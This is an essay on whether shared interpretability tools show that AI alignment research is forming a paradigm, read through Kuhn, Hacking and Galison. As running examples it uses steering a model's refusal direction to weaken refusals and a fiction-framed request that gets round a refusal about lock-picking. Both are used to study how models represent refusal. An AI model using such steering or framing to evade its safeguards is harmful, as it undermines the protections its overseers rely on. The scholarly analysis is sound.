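# Shared research tools as evidence of a paradigm in AI alignment

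## The question, the tools and what a paradigm is

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Its researchers work at competing companies and in universities, and they increasingly use the same tools: a technique called activation patching, open software libraries, public collections of small networks called sparse autoencoders, and saved copies of models that anyone can download. The field is young, and its researchers may share these tools without coming to study the same things.

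Suppose that two groups download the same language model and run the same published code on it. The code finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with refusing a request. Strengthening the pattern makes the model refuse more often, and weakening it makes the model comply. Both groups get identical results, but one writes that it has found how the model represents refusal, while the other writes that it has found a way to control refusal and that nobody yet knows how the model represents it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also use refusal as an example in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. They caution that a model may encode refusal in a complicated way across many layers, and that steering it with one pattern does not show that the pattern is the full representation or the only such pattern. Running the code again would not resolve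 the disagreement, since neither group doubts the results.

If the spread of tools brought agreement on such matters, that agreement would be a sign that alignment research is acquiring what historians of science call a paradigm.

### Paradigms, and the place of instruments in them

The term "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used it to mean a scientific achievement that a whole field recognises and, for a time, takes as its model of what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. Newton's *Opticks* was the paradigm for the study of light in the eighteenth century, and Benjamin Franklin's work was the paradigm for electricity. Each drew a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and left them many problems to solve.

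The followers then do normal science, which Kuhn compares to solving puzzles. The community expects each puzzle to have a solution, and has rules about which solutions count. One of his examples of a rule concerns an instrument. Someone who builds a device to measure the wavelength of light has to show, from optical theory, that the numbers it assigns to the lines of a spectrum are the ones that enter the theory as wavelengths. If he can't, his colleagues may well conclude that he has measured nothing. Instruments are thus part of a paradigm from the start. Kuhn's examples of scientific practice include "law, theory, application, and instrumentation together", and he says a field's commitments include its preferred types of apparatus and its views on how people may legitimately use them.

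In a postscript of 1969 Kuhn admitted that he had used "paradigm" in two senses. The broad sense covers everything that the members of a community share: laws, models, values, techniques. The narrow sense covers the solved problems from which students learn the trade, and for these he proposed the word "exemplar". The inclined plane and the pendulum are exemplars in physics, and so are instruments such as the calorimeter. Exemplars matter because a formula alone carries little content. Every physicist accepts $f = ma$, force equals mass times acceleration. For a falling body it becomes

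$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2}$$

and for a simple pendulum

$$mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}$$

and a student has to work through many such cases before he can look at an unfamiliar machine and pick out the forces and masses in it. An outsider who notices that everybody in a laboratory writes $f = ma$ has therefore learned little about whether they mean the same thing by it. Kuhn was sure that physicists mostly do, but his reason was that any disagreement would soon come out in what they went on to say to one another. A shared line of code deserves the same treatment as a shared formula.

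Kuhn calls a field pre-paradigm before it has a paradigm of this binding sort; the usual adjective today is "preparadigmatic". In such a field, schools compete, each writer rebuilds the subject from its foundations, and people argue often and deeply about methods, problems and what counts as a solution. Research on electricity was like this in the first half of the eighteenth century. Researchers all did electrical experiments and read each other's books, but there were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters.

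The Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, came out of this disorder. One school held that electricity was a fluid, so some of its members tried to bottle it. They held a glass vial of water in one hand, touched the water to a conductor running from an electrostatic generator, and got a severe shock when they later touched the water with the free hand. They did not know why the jar worked. It needs a conductor on the outside as well as the inside, and the experimenter's hand, connected to the ground through his body, served as the outer one. The jar also does not store the fluid. Franklin's success in explaining the device became the best argument for his theory, and once the theory had won, electricians designed much more special equipment. Kuhn's history therefore gives no simple way to infer consensus from a field's equipment, since a striking instrument can appear before the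 field agrees on what it is studying, and many more can follow once it does.

In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn also corrected his account of immature sciences, concluding that their competing schools have paradigms too. As a science matures, its paradigm changes in kind. It now identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures the clever practitioner of success. Asking whether interpretability "has a paradigm" is therefore of limited use. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses Kuhn's definition and counts two rival paradigms in the field. Some researchers hold that only models built to be explained can be explained, while others try to explain models that were not built for that purpose. A better but harder question is whether one set of problems and standards now binds people who used to belong to different schools.

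### What researchers look at inside a model

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve. A language model is a network that takes a text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting calculation by hand, so it needs explaining.

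Modern language models perform the calculation in a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for every token in the text. Such a list is an activation. Mathematically it is a vector, that is, a point or an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is the running total after layer $\ell$, then, apart from a rescaling step,

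$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

where the attention term mainly carries information from one token's position to another's, and the MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron") transforms the information at each position separately. The total at any layer is the initial encoding of the text plus everything that the layers so far have added. This is convenient for research. Because the contributions simply add up, an experimenter can remove one of them, or swap it for another, and watch what happens to the output.

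The numbers are hard to interpret because a single number, or neuron, often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so properties must share neurons. They therefore look for directions in the space of activations instead. On this view, a property such as "this request calls for a refusal" corresponds to a direction $\phi$. The product $\phi^{\top}h$ roughly measures how strongly the property is present in an activation $h$. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$, which is called steering.

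A property that a network represents in some such way is called a feature, but the field has no settled definition of the word. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers use even "feature" and "concept" inconsistently. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that accompanies a concept and causally influences its expression, and they allow for concepts that no human can name. Yet they also introduce "feature" as a term for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, so it remains unclear whether a structure that the model uses but humans can't interpret is a feature. Two groups could easily disagree about this without noticing.

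Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the matching activation from another run, to see how the output changes. An interpretability library is a software package for recording and altering a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct each of a model's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and a public suite is a collection of these networks, already trained, for others to use. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during or at the end of training, which lets different groups examine exactly the same model.

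### Four things on which researchers can agree

"Using the same tools" can describe several different degrees of agreement, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

1. *The same tool.* Two laboratories install the same library. One uses it to study how a model handles grammar, the other to look for signs of deception.
2. *The same procedure for using it.* Both laboratories patch activations between the same kinds of text, at the same places in the model, and measure the change in output in the same way.
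3. *The same research object.* Both take themselves to be studying the same thing, say the feature for refusal, and they share a test for deciding whether a finding in one model and a finding in another concern the same feature.
4. *The same problems and standards of success.* Both think refusal worth explaining, and both would reject an explanation that failed to predict how the model treats requests it had not yet met.

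The test in the third item is essential. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked two eminent scientists, a physicist and a chemist, whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation. The chemist said yes, because the atom behaves like a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. They presumably had the same particle in mind, but they lacked a common test for what counts as a molecule.

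Researchers who share a procedure can still agree on a wrong answer or disagree about what they have found, and both happened in the discovery of oxygen. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both examined the gas that red oxide of mercury gives off when heated, using the standard test for the goodness of air. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what was left. Ordinary air left one volume, and chemists expected any other gas to leave more. Both men found a residue close to one volume and wrongly took the gas for a form of air. Later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost no residue, a result that ordinary air could not give. By 1777 Lavoisier had concluded that the gas was a distinct substance, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. Priestley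 never accepted this. He thought the gas was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the stuff that burning bodies supposedly gave off. In the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, Kuhn argues more generally that during a revolution scientists see new things through instruments they have used all along.

Disagreement about the research object doesn't by itself show that a field has no paradigm. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century formed a working scientific community. They worked with constant proportions and combining weights, which had become standard through John Dalton's atomic theory, even though some of them vehemently denied that atoms existed. Kuhn concludes that the need for agreement depends on what a community does. The four kinds of agreement therefore don't form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. Researchers may share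 problems and standards while they dispute what their tools reveal. In mechanistic interpretability, even the aims differ. Some researchers want interventions that make models safer now, with or without a full explanation, while others hold out for a complete causal account of the computation.

The question, then, is how far agreement on tools is evidence of agreement on procedures, on research objects, and on problems and standards. It has the form of any question about evidence. Write $T$ for the spread of a tool and $O$ for a shared research object. The spread supports the claim that researchers share an object only to the extent that

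$$P(T \mid O) > P(T \mid \text{not } O)$$

that is, to the extent that the tool would have been less likely to spread among people who were studying different things. A free, well-documented library that saves a month of programming might spread almost as fast either way, and counting its users would then say very little. An instrument that nobody could use without first accepting a particular view of what it measures would be much better evidence.

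## Hacking: when using an instrument gives reason to believe in its objects

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that people could come to believe in the same thing by handling it, before they agreed on any theory of it. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he writes that building a microscope takes some theory, but "You do not need theory to use one." Few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, and he thinks physics is irrelevant to their sense of what is real in a cell.

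If interpretability tools work in the same way, they could lead rival laboratories to study the same object even while they disagree about how neural networks work. Hacking gave two arguments for believing in the objects an instrument deals with, one from electrons and one from microscopes. His 1992 essay makes it harder to apply either argument to an instrument just because the instrument is stable and popular.

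### Electrons as tools

A realist about theories holds that scientific theories aim at the truth and sometimes get close to it, while a realist about entities holds that the objects in those theories exist. Someone can believe in electrons while doubting every current theory of them. This was roughly Hacking's position, which philosophers call entity realism. *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* quotes his suspicion that arguments about whether theories represent the world would never settle the matter. He looked to experiments instead.

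One experiment in particular convinced him, and the London Review of Books retells the story in *Representing and Intervening*, its review of the book. Physicists were looking for a free quark, a particle that would carry one third or two thirds of the electron's charge. They took a tiny ball of the metal niobium and changed its electric charge little by little. An electron lowers the charge by one unit, $e$, and a positron, the electron's positive counterpart, raises it by one unit. The charge on the ball can therefore only be

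$$Q = q_0 + ne$$

where $n$ is a whole number and $q_0$ is whatever fraction is left over. If the ball holds no loose quark, $q_0$ is zero, and the charge passes through zero on its way from negative to positive. If it holds one, the charge skips zero and changes sign at plus or minus a third of $e$. Hacking asked how one alters the charge, and his friend told him that they spray the ball with positrons or electrons. "If you can spray them then they are real", Hacking concluded.

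The slogan leaves out half of the argument. The physicists also used the electrons to look for quarks. The reading notes *Hacking's definition of Scientific-realism and anti-realism* give Hacking's fuller statement, in which experimenters understand the causes and effects of the spraying and "use these to find out something else". Hacking's *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997) likewise calls such entities tools for producing new phenomena and investigating other parts of nature. His main example in the 1983 book is a device that produces beams of polarised electrons. Physicists took electrons for granted and used the device to show that certain weak interactions between particles are not symmetric between left and right.

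The quark search shows how much difference this makes, because the dispute over its results gave nobody a reason to doubt electrons. In the niobium experiment, William Fairbank's group at Stanford claimed to have seen fractional charges, while Giacomo Morpurgo, who ran a rival search, reported only whole ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) points out, they cannot both have been right.

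### Features as tools

Hacking's argument could also apply to features. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes them as "unseen entities that we must posit and discover like subatomic particles". On this view, researchers observe a network's behaviour and explain it by features, much as physicists explain a track in a detector by a particle.

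Steering a model along its refusal direction $\phi$ satisfies the weaker condition, that researchers can act on the object. (The trials of the tools address how reliably this works on practical problems.) The condition is weak because steering along $\phi$ could satisfy it either by strengthening the model's own representation of refusal or by disturbing several unrelated processes that happen to end in a refusal.

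To meet the stronger condition, researchers would have to use the feature to learn about something else. Suppose that a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock but complies when a user asks for the explanation as a scene in a novel. The model may have failed to recognise the disguised request as one to refuse, or it may have recognised it and complied anyway. Researchers who trusted $\phi$ could measure $\phi^{\top}h$ on that request. A low value would suggest that the model had not recognised it, while a high value would suggest that something later in the network had overridden the recognition, which the researchers could then look for. They would be using the feature to study disguised requests, as physicists use electrons to study other things.

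This works only if the researchers know fairly precisely what $\phi$ does. An electron changes the charge on the ball by exactly $e$, and without knowing this the physicists could not have distinguished a charge of zero from a third of $e$. If the direction also made the model suspicious or terse, or if it detected only the kinds of refusal in the examples used to compute it, the researchers would not know what a low value meant.

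Hacking's argument therefore suggests looking in the literature for laboratories that rely on each other's findings, as well as counting the people who use a tool. If one laboratory finds a feature and a rival laboratory uses it to investigate a different question, the rival's results depend on the feature. Such reliance is considerably better evidence of a shared research object than two laboratories running the same steering code.

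### Does manipulation need a theory?

Critics object that manipulation presupposes theory. A person who turns a knob and sees a needle move has manipulated something, but he can say that he sprayed electrons only if he already believes a good deal about electrons. The spraying therefore cannot give him a reason to believe in them that is independent of theory.

The usual reply is that Hacking needs only modest generalisations, such as that electrons carry negative charge, and no full theory of the electron. His history of microscopes lends some support to this. He reports that people once thought the field emission microscope showed something like the shadows of large molecules. Physicists later reversed the theory and decided that the images came from diffraction, the bending and interference of waves. People still regarded the pictures of the molecules as correct, so their belief in the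 molecules can't have depended very heavily on the earlier theory.

Hacking draws no sharp line between a modest generalisation and a theory. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, thinks the critics have misread him by assuming that knowledge consists of representing the world correctly, which leads them to look for a representation in every manipulation. She reads Hacking as a pragmatist in the tradition of John Dewey, who attacked the idea of the knower as a spectator. On her reading, the objection loses its force because it depends on a view of knowledge that Hacking never held.

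The more this reply succeeds, the less we can infer about researchers' theories from the tools they share. For example, a researcher can compute a steering direction by subtracting a model's average activation on requests it answers from its average activation on requests it refuses. She may believe that features are the basic units of the network's computation, or that "feature" is a handy word for whatever the subtraction returns. The procedure works equally well whichever she believes, so her use of it can't be evidence that she holds either belief.

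### Does successful manipulation show what the thing is?

People can also manipulate something successfully while being wrong about what it is, as Priestley was about oxygen and some early electricians were about the Leyden jar.

Entity realists can answer that Priestley really did have a gas in his vessel. They claim only that the thing exists, and they leave its description open to correction. This is reasonable for oxygen but harder to defend for the "holes" of semiconductor physics. A hole is a place in a crystal where an electron is missing, and it behaves like a particle with positive charge. Engineers inject holes, steer them with electric fields and use them to learn about the crystal, so holes seem to meet even Hacking's stronger condition. Yet one can argue that a hole is nothing more than electrons changing places. Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental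 Practice*, thinks that entity realism remains viable only if we accept a more modest, pragmatic notion of existence. Under that notion, two laboratories that agree a feature exists may be agreeing only that people can rely on it in their work.

The problem is sharper in neural networks because interpretability researchers can see everything inside a network, while physicists can't see electrons, and yet they still can't read off the right way to divide an activation into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that observations of a network are exact, experiments on it are perfectly reproducible, and researchers can intervene at any point with any precision. They compare this to a physicist who could move every atom at will and see subatomic particles with the naked eye.

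A toy case with two numbers is enough to show this. Let the activation be $h = (2, 0)$. One researcher describes it as a single feature, in the direction $(1,0)$, with strength 2. Another describes it as two features with strength 1 each:

$$(2,0) = 2\,(1,0) = 1\,(1,1) + 1\,(1,-1)$$

Both descriptions fit the activation exactly. If someone steers the model by adding $(1,0)$, the researcher with one feature will say its strength rose by 1, and the researcher with two features will say each rose by a half. The model's behaviour changes in the same way on either account, so successful steering doesn't show which description is right. In a real model the activation has thousands of entries, which allows many more rival descriptions.

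Every direction exists, since anyone can write it down, so the dispute is over whether the network's own computation uses a particular direction as a unit, rather than some mixture of it with others. To settle this, researchers need a further criterion. They might prefer the description with the fewest active features, or the one whose parts have separate effects on the output, and they may well disagree about which criterion is correct.

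Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network's behaviour has a correct explanation in terms of the structures the network has learned, and they call the ideal version of it the "ur-explanation". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, but to be explanatorily faithful it must also match the network's activations at each layer. This second test would rule out many wrong accounts, but it can't distinguish between the two descriptions of $(2,0)$, because they add up to the same activation. They also argue that a network has only one ur-explanation. Anyone who doubts this can accept all their measurements and still deny that the features on a given list are the real ones.

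### When different microscopes agree

Hacking's argument from microscopes starts from his first experience in a laboratory. Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets. Biologists call them dense bodies, which means only that they show up under an electron microscope without staining. The dots might matter to the biology of blood or be an artefact of the microscope.

To find out, the experimenters fixed thin slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope, picked out striking arrangements of dots, stained those specimens and photographed them again with a fluorescence microscope. They used the letters to match pictures of the same square, and the dots appeared in the same arrangement in both. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing physically in common, and Hacking thinks it would be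 a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern. His mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that the bodies were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the finished pictures.

Hacking's argument did not rely on a theory of dense bodies, since nobody knew what they were. If the argument is sound, people who disagree about platelets can still agree that the dots are there. Shared tools would have to produce the same kind of agreement among interpretability researchers to count as evidence of a paradigm.

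The strength of the argument depends on how independent the instruments are. If each of $k$ instruments has a probability $p$ of producing a particular artefact, and their errors are independent, the probability that they all produce it is $p^k$. With $p$ at one in ten and three instruments, that is one in a thousand. If they all go wrong for the same reason, it stays near one in ten, however many instruments there are. One might object that we need a theory of light to say which microscopes count as different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this is a fair question but maintains that the argument survives it, since different apparatus has different backgrounds and different systematic errors.

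In interpretability, it is easy to mistake agreement between similar tools for independent evidence. Two sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds are like two microscopes of the same make. Both can only describe an activation as a sum of a few directions, so if that assumption is wrong, it is wrong in both. Activation patching works differently, because it changes an activation and measures the effect on the output. If patching and an autoencoder separately picked out the same structure, their agreement would be stronger evidence. But if a researcher takes a direction from the autoencoder and then patches along it, the patching tests whether that direction has effects and provides little evidence about whether another way of dividing the activation would have been better. The comparisons across instruments and models address how far independent tools agree.

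Hacking's grid also has a counterpart within a single model, where researchers can name the layer, the token and the exact numbers they are looking at. These labels don't reliably match across models. Layer 12 of one model may not do the same thing as layer 12 of another, and the tenth number in one model's activations has nothing to do with the tenth number in the other's. A claim that two models share a feature therefore needs a separate test that the features are the same, which a common software library doesn't provide.

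Hacking also trusts what he sees of the grid because people made it with the structure he sees. Its makers draw it large in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Any kind of microscope then shows the letters they drew. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by building data or small networks with a known structure and testing whether a tool recovers it.

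Hacking did not consider agreement between instruments conclusive, or sufficient on its own. On a hot day, several people looking from different angles may all see a puddle on a dry road. In 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph as "the first photograph of the gene". The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense given what anyone then knew about genes. Such a picture could convince people that it showed a gene only once they better understood what genes do. Similarly, two methods might find the same structure in a model without establishing that it is "the refusal feature".

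### How an instrument can vindicate itself

In "The Self-Vindication of the Laboratory Sciences" (1992), Hacking asked why so much laboratory science lasts when so many of its parts can change. He listed fifteen parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, under three headings: ideas, which include questions, theories and models of the apparatus; things, which include the target under study, the detectors and the tools; and marks, which include the data and the work of assessing, reducing and interpreting them. When a result looks wrong, scientists can alter any of these parts, for example by repairing the detector, changing the analysis or revising the theory, until everything fits. Later tests of the theory use instruments that developed alongside it. In a passage quoted in Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), Hacking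 says that our theories fit the world so snugly more because "we have tailored each to the other" than because we have found out how the world is.

Hacking's (1990) review of Peter Galison's book *How Experiments End* highlights Galison's point that machines can have theoretical assumptions built into them. One example comes from the search for weak neutral currents, interactions in which particles exchange no electric charge. The designers of one experiment set it up to record only events with a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, but neutral currents don't produce the energetic muons it was built to detect. The experiment could have run for years without recording a neutral current, and the data would have looked orderly. The group changed the design only after others stressed to them how important the search was.

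Sparse autoencoders leave plenty of room for this kind of adjustment. Researchers start from the idea that a network represents properties as directions and that only a few are active at once, and they train the autoencoder on that assumption. Then they look for dictionary entries that a person can describe. If they find too few, they change the size of the dictionary or the penalty on active entries and retrain the autoencoder. The idea, the apparatus and the analysis end up fitting one another, but they might fit nearly as well if the network computed in some other way, because every adjustment was meant to improve the fit. Someone who downloads a ready-made suite inherits these choices and may never see the alternatives that its makers tried and dropped.

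Iseda argues in *Did Hacking Convert?* that the 1992 essay does not abandon entity realism. Hacking still thought that experimenters create phenomena, such as the photoelectric effect in a pure state, but not electrons. However, the entity under study had become one of fifteen elements of experiments, and some experiments lack it. One can therefore accept the essay and still believe in electrons, but one can't treat a smoothly running practice as proof that there is an entity behind it.

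This limits the argument from electrons, since a steering method may work reliably only because researchers kept the models, prompts and measures on which it worked. It also limits the argument from microscopes, since researchers may tune two instruments until they agree, and the tuning then explains the agreement. The argument from microscopes is also weaker when laboratories share a tool. If ten laboratories use the same suite of autoencoders, they can compare their results easily, but for Hacking's argument those results count as coming from one microscope.

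Hacking, however, meant the essay for mature laboratory science. He said that research at the frontier can be very unstable, which describes much of interpretability. Adjustment can also fail, as it did when Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for errors once they had the value of 1 that their model predicted. Because the quantity was important, others kept measuring it and settled on a value that contradicted the model.

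Shared tools can help expose a bad result as well as protect it. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but six other experiments found none. His critics exchanged data and analysis programs, ran Weber's preferred analysis on their own data, and still found no waves. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors. Their own analysis picked up the pulses, but Weber's method missed them.

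## Galison: how tools pass between groups that disagree

Joseph Weber's critics could run his analysis on their own data because everyone was looking for gravitational waves. Tools also pass between people who agree on much less. The historian of physics Peter Galison argues in *Trading Zone*, an essay drawn from his book *Image and Logic* (1997), that physicists who work together often disagree about what they are studying, and that this disagreement makes physics stronger. If interpretability is similar, rival laboratories could share tools for a very long time without agreeing on what they are studying.

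### Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers

Galison divides twentieth-century physicists into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, and calls each group a subculture. Each has its own journals and conferences, and increasingly its own doctorates. Few people move between them. Enrico Fermi is a hero to particle physicists because he contributed to both theory and experiment, which hardly anyone has done since. The groups also disagree about which entities exist and what it takes to show that they do. Kuhn used such differences to tell one scientific community from another, so by his tests physics looks like at least three communities.

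The logical positivists, a school of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, thought that observations accumulate steadily while theories change. Kuhn and other critics replied that observation depends on theory, so a revolution in theory disrupts everything at once. Galison thinks the subcultures of physics, such as theorists and experimenters, usually go through major changes at different times. Quantum mechanics overturned physical theory in 1926 and 1927, but experimenters went on measuring spectra, specific heats and the radiation of hot bodies much as before. He calls this pattern intercalation, and compares it to the way a bricklayer staggers the joints in a wall so that it won't split. The pattern also has a practical reason, which is that people who want to test a radically new theory will use instruments they already trust.

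Interpretability researchers could therefore all change their minds about what a feature is and go on patching activations exactly as they do now.

Galison also disagrees with Hacking, who trusted experiment more than theory and doubted entities that only theory calls for, such as black holes. Galison replies that theorists aren't free to posit whatever they like. If they change the sign of a term, the theory may violate a symmetry, and if they leave out a particle, the probabilities may stop making sense. Black holes follow from the equations under a huge range of assumptions about matter. He thinks such constraints and robust results persuade theorists much as a stable effect persuades experimenters. On his view, a successful steering experiment wouldn't automatically count for more than a good theoretical objection to it.

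### Trading without agreeing

The more independent Galison made his subcultures, the harder it was to see how they could help one another. Theorists and experimenters who mean different things by "mass" would seem to have little to talk about. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), Galison recalls that he had wanted a picture of layered strength, like a stone wall, but had ended up with "delaminating plywood".

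Galison found an answer in anthropology. Some peasants in the Cauca Valley of Colombia used to baptise money. A godparent hid a peso note in one hand during a child's baptism, and people believed the note received the blessing and the child's name. Its owner would quietly call it by name when spending it, and expected it to come back with other money. A landowner who kept a shop thought of pesos as ordinary capital. The peasant could still buy eggs from him, since both knew how to exchange a note for eggs and neither had to know what the other thought the note was. A trading zone is a setting in which groups with different beliefs coordinate locally in this way.

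Galison's main example from physics is the mass of the electron. Max Abraham thought this mass came entirely from the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field, and he pictured the electron as a rigid sphere. Hendrik Lorentz agreed about where the mass came from but thought the sphere flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added a force to stop Lorentz's electron from blowing apart. Albert Einstein started from how people measure space and time with rulers and clocks, and did not try to derive mass from electricity. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend held that in cases like this there is no single measurement of mass, because each theory has its own.

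The physicists didn't behave as if he were right. Two experimenters, Kaufmann and Bucherer, sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields and measured their mass at right angles to their motion. All four theorists treated the results as relevant to their theories. When Kaufmann's results contradicted Lorentz's hypothesis, Lorentz wrote that he had to abandon it. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but he predicted the same quantity from his own theory and designed a modified version of the experiment.

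So the physicists agreed on how to use the apparatus and on which results would count against whose theory. They shared some standards, even though they disagreed about what mass was. Similarly, laboratories that disagree about what a refusal direction represents could still agree on what counts as a failed attempt to remove refusal.

Sometimes groups share an entire procedure. Suppose that a signal takes a time $2T$ to travel from clock A to clock B and back, and that each leg takes the same time. If A sends a signal at time $t_A$, B should set his clock on receiving it to

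$$t_B = t_A + T$$

French military geographers set clocks this way every day to make maps. Poincaré, who worked with them on longitude, also used the rule in his physics and philosophy to say what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. Galison denies that the rule belongs to one field, whether engineering, physics or philosophy, and is borrowed by the other two. An observer watching people set clocks could not have told who was making maps and who was revising the concept of time.

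### Image and logic

Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, sorts the detectors of particle physics and their makers into two traditions. The image tradition used cloud chambers, photographic emulsions and bubble chambers, which show a particle's track as a picture. One very good picture, a "golden event", might persuade people that a new particle existed. The logic tradition used Geiger–Müller counters, spark chambers and wire chambers. Its physicists counted large numbers of events electronically and argued from the statistics.

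Teachers passed each tradition on to their students, along with ideas about what an experimenter should be. Luis Alvarez ran his bubble chamber at Berkeley like a factory, with hundreds of workers. Physicists in the logic tradition rejected this way of working because they thought a real experimenter builds, runs and analyses the experiment himself, and can adjust the apparatus as he goes.

The two traditions eventually merged. By the 1980s electronic detectors could assemble pictures from masses of counts, so physicists no longer had to choose between pictures and counts. Galison thinks the merger was easier because physicists in the logic tradition had adopted track-analysis programs written by physicists in the image tradition. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that common software will unify interpretability, because physicists who disagreed about what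 counted as a demonstration shared programs before they shared a way of working.

The historian Jeff Hughes doubts that the two traditions were ever that separate. In the same symposium, he points out that Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini were already using electronic counters to control a cloud chamber in 1932 and 1933. He also criticizes Galison for following the instruments we now know mattered. In 1919 the cloud chamber was one device among many in its laboratory, and nobody could have known how productive it would be. The same criticism applies to anyone who studies activation patching and sparse autoencoders because they are popular today. The tools that researchers tried and dropped would help explain why these two spread, but they are much harder to find.

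Hughes also has a deeper objection, which is that Galison describes fierce arguments over machines and methods but then treats the particles that come out of them as obvious. This seems to me a fair description of the gap in the theory, whatever one thinks of the history, because an account of how people cooperate without agreeing doesn't explain how they came to agree.

### From pidgin to creole

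Galison answers that the means of exchange can grow. He takes his model from linguistics. A pidgin is a simplified language that people create to trade, and nobody speaks it as a mother tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to grow up speaking it. The Motu people of New Guinea, for example, used a simplified version of their language to exchange pots and sea products for game. Under British rule the police, many of whom were not native speakers, adopted and extended it. Prisoners carried it home to their villages, and it eventually became developed enough for radio programmes.

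Physicists simplify for outsiders too. In the 1960s James Bjorken and Sidney Drell planned one textbook on quantum field theory but wrote two volumes. The first taught experimenters to draw Feynman diagrams, which are pictures of particle collisions, and to turn each part of a diagram into a term in a calculation. The second gave theorists the proofs. Both volumes use the symbol $\Psi$, but in the first it stands for the wave function of a single particle, and in the second it is an operator at every point of space and time that can create and destroy particles. Galison calls this a radical difference over what exists, yet readers of either volume could agree on how a photon recoils from an electron. The manual for an interpretability library is a bit like the first volume, because it can teach someone to patch an activation without settling what the activation represents.

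Wartime work on radar went further. At the Radiation Laboratory in Massachusetts, physicists knew the general theory of electromagnetic fields but found it too cumbersome for designing devices. Radio engineers had simple rules for circuits, but the rules failed for microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of the components. The two groups learned to replace a complicated component with an imaginary simple circuit that had the same inputs and outputs. After the war, students could learn microwave electronics as a separate subject, without first becoming field theorists or radio engineers. Julian Schwinger, one of the physicists, applied the habit of ignoring whatever doesn't affect the output to fundamental theory, which helped him get finite predictions from quantum electrodynamics.

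Such a creole comes fairly close to what Kuhn meant by a paradigm, since newcomers learn its problems and methods together. But many exchange languages never become creoles. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped that "neutronics" would become a field, but it more or less disappeared.

### Galison's answers to his critics

Critics asked whether the idea of a trading zone excludes anything if every science is a mixture. Galison accepts that the idea needs limits, and says it applies only where each side has a fairly stable set of practices, values and meanings that tend to occur together. He says it would be a mistake, for example, to split Gregor Mendel's work on heredity into a theoretical biology and an experimental biology that traded with each other.

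Two AI companies can compete fiercely for customers while their interpretability researchers have the same training and read the same papers. Those researchers would belong to one subculture, so explaining why they use the same library would not require a trading zone. A trading zone seems more likely between researchers who want useful interventions now and those who hold out for a full causal account.

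Other critics thought that describing these exchanges as trade assumed the groups were equals. Galison answers with the radar case, in which the physicists had more prestige and ran the programme but still took their methods of calculation from the engineers. He allows for an extreme case in which a powerful laboratory reproduces itself elsewhere and takes nothing from the locals. In that case, the spread of its tools would measure the laboratory's influence.

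Galison told those who feared he had turned laboratories into mere talk that he counts diagrams, circuits and computer code as languages. When accused of reducing science to a market, he replied that exchange requires neither money nor a common scale of value, only what he calls a "thin description", which people can accept without agreeing on its full significance. For example, physicists with different theories can look at the same bubble-chamber picture and agree that a neutrino has hit an electron. "Adding this vector made the model refuse less often" is a thin description in the same sense.

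The smallest trading zone Galison knows of consisted of one number. Mathematicians had spent decades counting the curves of various degrees on a certain surface, and had found 2,875 of the first degree and 609,250 of the second. For the third, two Norwegian mathematicians used a computer and got 2,682,549,425. String theorists, working from the way strings scatter off each other, got 317,206,375. Neither group could follow the other's methods. Then the Norwegians found and corrected an error in their program, and got the physicists' number. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

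The two groups caught the mistake because their tools were as independent as Hacking's two microscopes.

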